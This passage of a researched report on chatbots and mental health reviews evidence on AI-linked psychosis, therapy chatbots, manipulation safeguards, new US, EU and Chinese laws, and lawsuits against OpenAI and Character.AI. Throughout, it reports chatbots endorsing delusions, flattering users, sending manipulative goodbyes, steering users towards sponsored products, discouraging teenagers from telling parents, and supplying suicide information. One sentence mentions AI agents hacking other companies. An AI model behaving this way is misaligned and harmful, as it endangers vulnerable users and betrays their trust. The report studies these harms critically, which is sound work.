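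OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *AI in Psychotherapy* (Neacșu, 2026) applies these rates to 900 million weekly users, which gives about 630,000 and 1.3 million people respectively. These are estimates of how many people in crisis a chatbot may encounter, not how many it has harmed, since many of them would have been ill or suicidal without it.

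### Does the illness come first?

People who are becoming ill often sleep badly and withdraw from others, and a chatbot is available all night. Heavy use could therefore be a symptom of the illness. Delusions have also long included the technology of their time, such as radio and television, without being caused by it.

The Vanderbilt records partly support this objection. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded conversations with a chatbot, so for them AI may have been only the subject of the delusion. Of the patients the raters classified as having AI psychosis, 64% seemed to have an existing condition that the chatbot had made worse.

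Individual cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Six weeks into treatment for a first episode of psychosis, he had improved little and had begun spending most evenings alone with an AI. The chatbot may have undermined his treatment, or he may have turned to it because the treatment was not working. In another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors thought the chatbot had affected the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment, but did not consider it the main cause.

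The most direct attempt to answer the objection uses the same 19 people's conversations. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, reasoned that if the chatbots were merely echoing their users, then a chatbot's messages should not help to predict what the user would write next, once the user's own earlier messages were taken into account. In simplified form, their model was:

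log-odds that the next user message is delusional = baseline + fading effect of the user's earlier delusional messages + fading effect of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages

The model fitted the conversations much better when it included the chatbot's effect on the user. On average, this effect raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by about 46%, roughly as much as the user's own earlier messages did. Users had a stronger immediate effect on chatbots, but it faded sooner. The chatbot's earlier messages had the largest effect over time, nearly tripling the odds that its later messages would continue the delusion. A chatbot therefore needs to be able to change course after a bad reply as well as avoid giving one.

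Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that prediction does not prove causation. A user might hint at a delusion too faintly for the labelling model to detect. If the chatbot then spelled it out and the user agreed, the chatbot's message would predict the user's even though the idea came from the user. The participants had also come forward because they or others thought a chatbot had harmed them. Even so, the result counts against the view that the chatbots only reflected an illness that was developing independently of them.

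An experiment that tried to cause delusions would be unethical, but researchers could randomly give extra protection to some people who already use chatbots heavily. If fewer of them became ill than heavy users without the protection, that would be good evidence that the ordinary version of the chatbot does harm.

The objection is also weaker than it looks, because an illness can lead someone to a chatbot that then makes the illness worse. Tomas might have become suspicious of the van without the chatbot, but he might also have spoken to his doctor sooner if it had not agreed with him. If illness draws people to chatbots, an operator should expect illness to be more common among its heaviest users.

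Patients in a first psychotic episode may be at particular risk. In the Vanderbilt preprint, 61% of those with AI psychosis were in their first episode, a larger share than in the comparison groups. With no earlier episode to learn from, they may not recognise the signs or have reason to distrust their own judgement. But first episodes often occur in young people, who may also use chatbots more, so the difference need not reflect greater susceptibility.

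### Chatbots as therapists

Good therapy also depends on trust, and therapists call their working bond with a patient the therapeutic alliance. They can maintain this bond without agreeing with everything the patient believes. Aquilina and colleagues explain that clinicians treating psychosis acknowledge the patient's distress without endorsing the delusion. A therapist could tell Tomas that it must be frightening to feel watched, ask how he has been sleeping, and gently explore other explanations for the van.

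Neacșu suggests that chatbots can take over part of the therapeutic alliance when users see them as trustworthy and non-judgemental. They are also patient and, unlike therapists, always available. But a patient who gets used to a chatbot's constant approval may find it harder to accept a therapist who disagrees.

The bond can also rest on a misunderstanding. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 articles on chatbots as therapists. One concern in these articles is a "therapeutic misconception", in which users overestimate how much therapeutic help a chatbot can give. Another is that users will falsely believe the chatbot cares about them, become strongly attached, and feel let down when they realise it does not. Someone who thinks they are already in therapy may also stop looking for a therapist.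 These concerns are mostly theoretical, since only about a tenth of the articles used empirical methods such as surveys or interviews.

Other authors in the review reply that imitated empathy may be enough to help people understand themselves, and that tired therapists sometimes only imitate empathy too. This is a fair point about the quality of a conversation, but therapists have professional duties even when they feel little sympathy, and commercial chatbots have no such duties. The US National Eating Disorders Association took its chatbot Tessa offline after it gave harmful weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders.

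Therapy chatbots can reduce symptoms. Early ones such as Woebot and Tess, which followed structured programmes, reduced them in the short term, but a 2019 review cited by Aquilina and colleagues found little evidence that such chatbots worked better than other activities. In a randomised trial described by Moore and colleagues, American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. Their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list.

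Random assignment is a major advantage over the records of delusional conversations, because people who were already recovering could not choose to be in the Therabot group. But people on a waiting list know they are not being treated, so some of the benefit may have come from expecting to improve or from having something to do each day. The comparison also cannot show whether Therabot works as well as a therapist, or whether a bond with it contributed to the improvement. Østergaard is "not impressed" by the trials of therapy chatbots so far and wants researchers to test the chatbots as rigorously as other treatments.

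Therabot's results also do not show that a general-purpose chatbot is safe for someone with psychosis, because the trial tested a chatbot designed for therapy on people with other conditions. For a depressed person who cannot get an appointment, a tested chatbot may be better than waiting. Some patients in the Danish records used chatbots in possibly constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Tomas, however, would need a chatbot that could stay friendly while expressing doubt that the van was there for him.

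## Safeguards and legal limits

Only the developer of Tomas's chatbot can make it express doubt while staying friendly. Many other safeguards are simpler, such as a notice on the screen or a limit on what a chatbot remembers. A safeguard can protect users only if it interferes with how a chatbot influences them, but researchers have tested few safeguards directly.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Evidence |
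|---|---|---|
| Telling users they are talking to an AI | The false belief that a person is speaking | May help people who would otherwise be fooled; does little for those who already know |
| Plain, non-relational wording | Emotional closeness | Adolescents feel less close to a plainer chatbot; the effect on their decisions is unknown |
| Limits on memory | The use of stored fears and secrets | Memory had little effect on attachment over four weeks; longer periods are untested |
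| Break reminders | Very long sessions | Little direct evidence |
| Clean endings | Pressure to stay | Adults left much sooner after a neutral goodbye |
| Tools that flag manipulative replies | Influence that users fail to notice | Reduced influence in two experiments |
| Age checks | Children using features meant for adults | Little direct evidence; many children get past existing age limits |
| Parental controls | Use that no adult knows about | Little direct evidence |
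| Referral to a person | Dependence on the chatbot's advice alone | Some newer models do this more often; it is unclear how many users follow it up |

### Notices, wording and memory

A notice that a chatbot is an AI should help people who would otherwise mistake it for a human. In the experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, people changed their minds more when they thought they were debating a human. But most people who use ChatGPT or Replika already know they are talking to an AI, as did the teenagers who felt guilty towards their companions. Freire and colleagues point out that this knowledge may not stop people from responding as if the program had a human-like mind.

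Krook argues that labelling a chatbot as AI can increase trust in it, perhaps because a company that admits to using AI seems honest. Krook also cites a 2020 experiment by Shi and colleagues in which some people still thought a chatbot was human after being notified that it was a chatbot. This shows that people can miss or disbelieve a notice, but it doesn't show that a notice increases trust.

Labels on advertisements may have similar limits. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products. Adding the word "Sponsored" did not significantly weaken the effect of this steering. OpenAI's promise to label its advertisements is therefore less reassuring than its promise to keep them out of ChatGPT's answers.

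Experiments comparing relational chatbots with transparent ones, and friendly chatbots with cold ones, suggest that plainer wording would make users less attached. It may do little to change adults' decisions, since warmth has had little effect on their trust. But it could improve the advice, because models trained to be warm made more mistakes.

A limit on memory would stop a chatbot from using a user's fear of being left out to influence them a week later. This limit is hard to verify because chatbots can still reveal personal details after a user deletes the stored memories. A regulator would have to test what a chatbot can recall as well as check its settings page.

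Break reminders often come too late to be useful. California and New York set the interval at three hours in their first chatbot laws, but OpenAI says teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. A reminder after three hours would reach only the heaviest users, who may also be the most likely to ignore it.

The evidence for neutral goodbyes is better, since people in the farewell experiments left much sooner after a neutral goodbye than after a manipulative one. Users would lose almost nothing if companion apps stopped sending manipulative goodbyes.

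### Warnings during the conversation

Smith and colleagues built an interface called DISARM that warns people while a chatbot is trying to manipulate them. It interrupts the conversation early on with a notice that the chatbot may be manipulative, then labels suspicious replies. Users can open a label to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. In a pilot with 12 people, hardly anyone used a detailed side panel that listed every tactic so far, so the researchers replaced it with a short summary.

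In the main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Those who had DISARM shifted their beliefs 78% less towards that aim than those who did not. They also considered the advice more biased and the chatbot less reliable.

This is a large effect, but the opening notice alone might have produced much of it, since the comparison group received no warning. Every participant also talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment did not test whether a false alarm from the tool would make people distrust an honest one. A mistaken warning about a doctor's correct advice could lead a patient to stop taking a medicine.

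Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a similar tool, in which an animated dog watches the conversation. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, promoted brands or used other manipulative tactics. Without the dog, participants followed the chatbot's steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. Brief warnings from the dog at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%.

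When people also had to type a response to each warning, they followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not reliably different from either of the other figures. Explaining the tactics to people beforehand did not significantly reduce the rate either. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed modest benefits.

The warnings worked without making people better at spotting manipulation. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply. Flattery was especially hard to notice. Participants flagged it 4% of the time and followed the accompanying recommendation 77% of the time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it are separate. Teaching children to recognise manipulation by a chatbot may therefore protect them less than one would expect.

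### Age checks, parents and referral

Age checks let an operator apply other safeguards to the right people, though they do not themselves reduce a chatbot's influence. Operators usually ask for a date of birth, but this works badly, since many children use chatbots officially meant for older users. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), operators may accept a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be under 18. California will have operators rely mainly on an age bracket supplied by the user's device or app store.

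Parental controls involve an adult who might notice bad advice. They depend on parents having time to use them and the child accepting them, yet the adolescents who preferred a friend-like chatbot tended to have poorer family relationships. California's new law partly addresses this by making the protective settings the default. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), nobody can relax those settings unless a parent has linked an account to the child's.

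Referring users to another person gives them the independent advice that courts look for when they suspect undue influence. Chatbots do not always make such referrals, even for users with suicidal thoughts, as the conversations of the 19 harmed users showed. Users can also ignore a correct referral. A teenager who sees a telephone number may close the window, and a message to the parents will not help if they are the cause of the distress.

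### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques (Article 5(1)(a)) and those that exploit people's vulnerabilities (Article 5(1)(b)). The table applies these provisions to two examples, the companion chatbot that tells a lonely thirteen-year-old it will be sad if she leaves and the hospital consent assistant that presents a drug trial's benefits before its risks.

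| What a regulator has to show | The companion | The consent assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Article 5(1)(a)** | | |
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Likely, if the operator uses the line to prolong conversations | Likely, if the hospital chose the order to raise enrolment |
| An appreciably weaker ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful, since she knows how late it is | Possible, if patients underestimate the risks |
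| A decision the person would not otherwise have made | Likely, if she had meant to go to sleep | Hard to prove for any one patient |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Unlikely from one late night, possible from months of them | Possible, if the drug has serious side effects |
| **Article 5(1)(b)** | | |
| Exploitation of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Likely, because of her age | Uncertain, because not every illness is a disability |
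| Material distortion of behaviour | Possible | Possible |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | As above | As above |

The girl has a better case under the vulnerability rule, because a regulator would not have to show that the companion used a particular technique or impaired an informed decision. Her age counts as a vulnerability, though her loneliness alone might not. Neither rule requires proof that the operator wanted to harm her, since it is enough that the system distorted her behaviour.

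The vulnerability rule fits patients less well. The Act borrows its definition of disability from another European law, which refers to long-term impairments. Someone with advanced dementia would qualify. Ruth, who has just learned that she has cancer, might not, even though her fear and exhaustion could make her easier to steer. The Act's introduction also protects lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, which should reassure hospitals that use a chatbot to encourage exercise.

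The requirement of significant harm is the main obstacle in both cases. Under the Act, harm can accumulate, so a regulator could in principle count the combined harm from a year of late nights. But Krook doubts that the Act will prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots, because each conversation can seem insignificant by itself. A regulator would need records covering many months and would have to separate the chatbot's effect from everything else in the girl's life.

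For the consent assistant, the more useful law is the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which prohibits undue influence, including financial influence, on people to join a trial of a medicine and does not require proof of harm. A hospital that designed its explanation to earn recruitment fees would face more legal risk under that rule than under the AI Act.

### California, New York and China

American states began by requiring notices and crisis procedures. New York's first law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, when the governor sent companies a reminder about it (WSHU, *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots*, 2025). Operators must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, for example by referring users to a crisis centre, and must remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human (governor's announcement, via Flack Broadcasting).

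California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content and to give users known to be minors a reminder at least every three hours (TechInformed). Operators must also prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). Users injured by a violation may sue.

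Both states have since passed much stricter laws for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's on 28 October. The main chatbot restrictions in both laws are not yet in force.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main restrictions start | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Most generative chatbots that hold an ongoing conversation |
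| Claims to have feelings | Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent them | Banned |
| Flattery | Reasonable measures against excessive flattery | Banned |
| Memory | Off by default; a parent can turn it on | No use of health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago |
| Time limits | One hour per session and two hours per day by default | None |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm | The attorney general |

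The companion's goodnight message would be much easier to challenge under New York's or California's law than in Europe. New York bans emotional appeals and any suggestion that a chatbot has human emotions. California requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming emotions or discouraging breaks. The states' lawyers would not have to prove that the girl lost sleep, because these rules address process harm. The European ban applies only when outcome harm has happened or is likely.

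Both laws also target chatbot answers that would discourage Ines from telling her doctor about her missed injections when she asks whether she should. New York bans responses that discourage users from seeking help from professionals or appropriate adults, and California has a similar rule about health and safety concerns.

Children in California may temporarily lose some protection. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors and sets no separate date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after they are signed, so the old duties would end six months before most of the new ones begin.

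The law also gives operators some leeway. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that an operator must alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But the law's text allows an operator that finds an imminent threat to connect the child to a crisis line instead. The law also requires independent safety audits, the first by 2029, but exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. This delay probably applies to many of the companion apps that use manipulative farewells.

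The new restrictions protect only people under 18. Marta and Ruth will still have to rely mostly on the older rules about crises and disclosure, which don't stop a companion chatbot from begging an adult to stay or a hospital from changing the order in which it presents a trial's risks.

China's internet regulator proposed broader protection in draft rules on human-like AI services, published for comment in December 2025. The draft would prohibit emotional manipulation of users of any age and require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship. If a user clearly spoke of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact. This would go further than the American crisis rules, but it would require the operator to monitor very private conversations.

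### The lawsuits

Most of these laws are too new for courts to have applied them, so families have sued under older rules about defective products and negligence. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its companion characters and that the company had designed the product to create this dependence. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

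In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit and several others. Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to rely on Section 230, the American law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. By June 2026, more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI alone.

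*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a note. OpenAI denies causing his death. It argued in court that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

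California named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The State Senate press release *A Victory for Children* states as fact that he died after "coaching by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* more carefully attributes the claim to his family. A legislature can reasonably act on a risk before a court has decided a case, but passing a law does not establish what happened in that case.

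On 14 October 2026, Iowa, Arizona, Montana, Arkansas, Nebraska, Idaho, Kansas and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and assisted with suicide and violence. They cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

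Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. If true, this would be close to undue influence, because it would make teenagers rely more on the chatbot and cut them off from independent advice.

The eight states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer-protection laws and creating a public nuisance, and want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, according to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some of their complaints, such as those about AI agents that hacked into other companies, have little to do with manipulation. Florida had sued OpenAI in June. In the same week that the eight states sued, private plaintiffs filed four more cases about alleged harm from OpenAI's products, as well as a proposed class action about children's data.

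OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for children and that it will keep improving them. According to company figures reported in *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (Levy, 2026), nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and the average teenager spends less than 15 minutes a day on it. The company also pointed to its break reminders and its safeguards against content about self-harm and eating disorders. The average gives little information about the few teenagers who talk to ChatGPT for hours and are the most likely to appear in a lawsuit.

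### What the cases can show about causation

A family that sues over a death normally has to persuade a court that the chatbot more likely than not contributed substantially to it. Complete conversation records can show what the chatbot wrote, whether it discouraged the person from getting help, and how the person replied, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. Suicide seldom has a single cause, and a person may turn to a chatbot because they are already in danger.

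A verdict for the family would therefore be a judgement about one person on the available evidence. It would not show how often chatbots contribute to suicide, because families sue only after serious harm has occurred. A verdict for OpenAI would not show that ChatGPT is safe for other people, either. The Character.AI settlements establish even less, since companies may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, whether or not they were at fault.

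Consumer-protection cases usually depend on whether a company misled the public, so the states may be able to win those claims by showing that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety, without proving that the chatbot caused any particular death. The public-nuisance claims require a closer link to actual harm.

Lawsuits can reveal what a company knew and intended, because courts can order it to hand over internal messages, test results and records of design decisions, which outside researchers rarely see. Records showing that a company kept a sycophantic model because it made people stay longer would be much better evidence of motive than an audit of the chatbot's replies.

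Legal pressure can also change products before a court rules on causation. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. Meta then urged competitors to adopt similar measures.

### Free speech, privacy and lost benefits

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. New York's ban on chatbot replies framed as personal opinions could be vulnerable to a challenge because the ban depends on what the chatbot writes. A program may have no right to free speech, but the company that built it might, and users have an interest in receiving information. The lawyer Kandi Parsons expects lawsuits if states pass more restrictive AI laws that come close to infringing the right to free speech (Parsons, 2026, *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's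 Online Safety Bills Into Law*).

Vague wording makes legal limits harder to apply. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A chatbot that congratulates a child on difficult homework might be flattering the child or giving accurate feedback. California's reference to praise "disproportionate to the context" is easier to apply, though operators and regulators will still disagree about particular replies.

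Privacy objections are strongest against age checks. To give an adult the features that New York bans for children, an operator must first establish that the user is an adult, so the law also affects adults. To limit the intrusion, New York requires operators to offer more than one method, including one that needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must normally delete the information straight after the check. People who want to discuss an illness or their sexuality may still hesitate to prove their age first.

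Protecting children in crisis can conflict with their privacy. California requires operators to keep, for at least three years, records of conversations that show serious self-harm or a risk of it. Those records could help a family find out what happened, but a teenager who knows about them may say less. The law allows an operator not to alert a parent if the alert could put the child in serious danger.

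Restrictions can also take away things that help children. In 2025, Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, AB 1064, because he feared it would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for minors, according to the veto message in California Legislature's *AB 1064*. OpenAI supported Adam's Law on the grounds that it preserved access to useful tools. Companies may also support such laws for commercial reasons because, as Parsons points out, they generally prefer their competitors to face the same requirements.

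This objection applies more strongly to New York's law. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version covered tutoring, language-learning and accessibility tools. The final law exempts research and technical assistance tools only if they cannot respond on other topics, so a general assistant that helps with biology homework would not qualify.

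The limit on memory could both help and harm Ines. On Sunday night, a chatbot that followed New York's rule could not bring up her quarrel with Carla or her fear of being left out. It also could not take into account her type 1 diabetes, which makes her missed injections urgent, unless she mentioned it again. California's restriction exempts information necessary for a child's safety, so a chatbot could remember her diabetes but could not use her loneliness to keep her talking.
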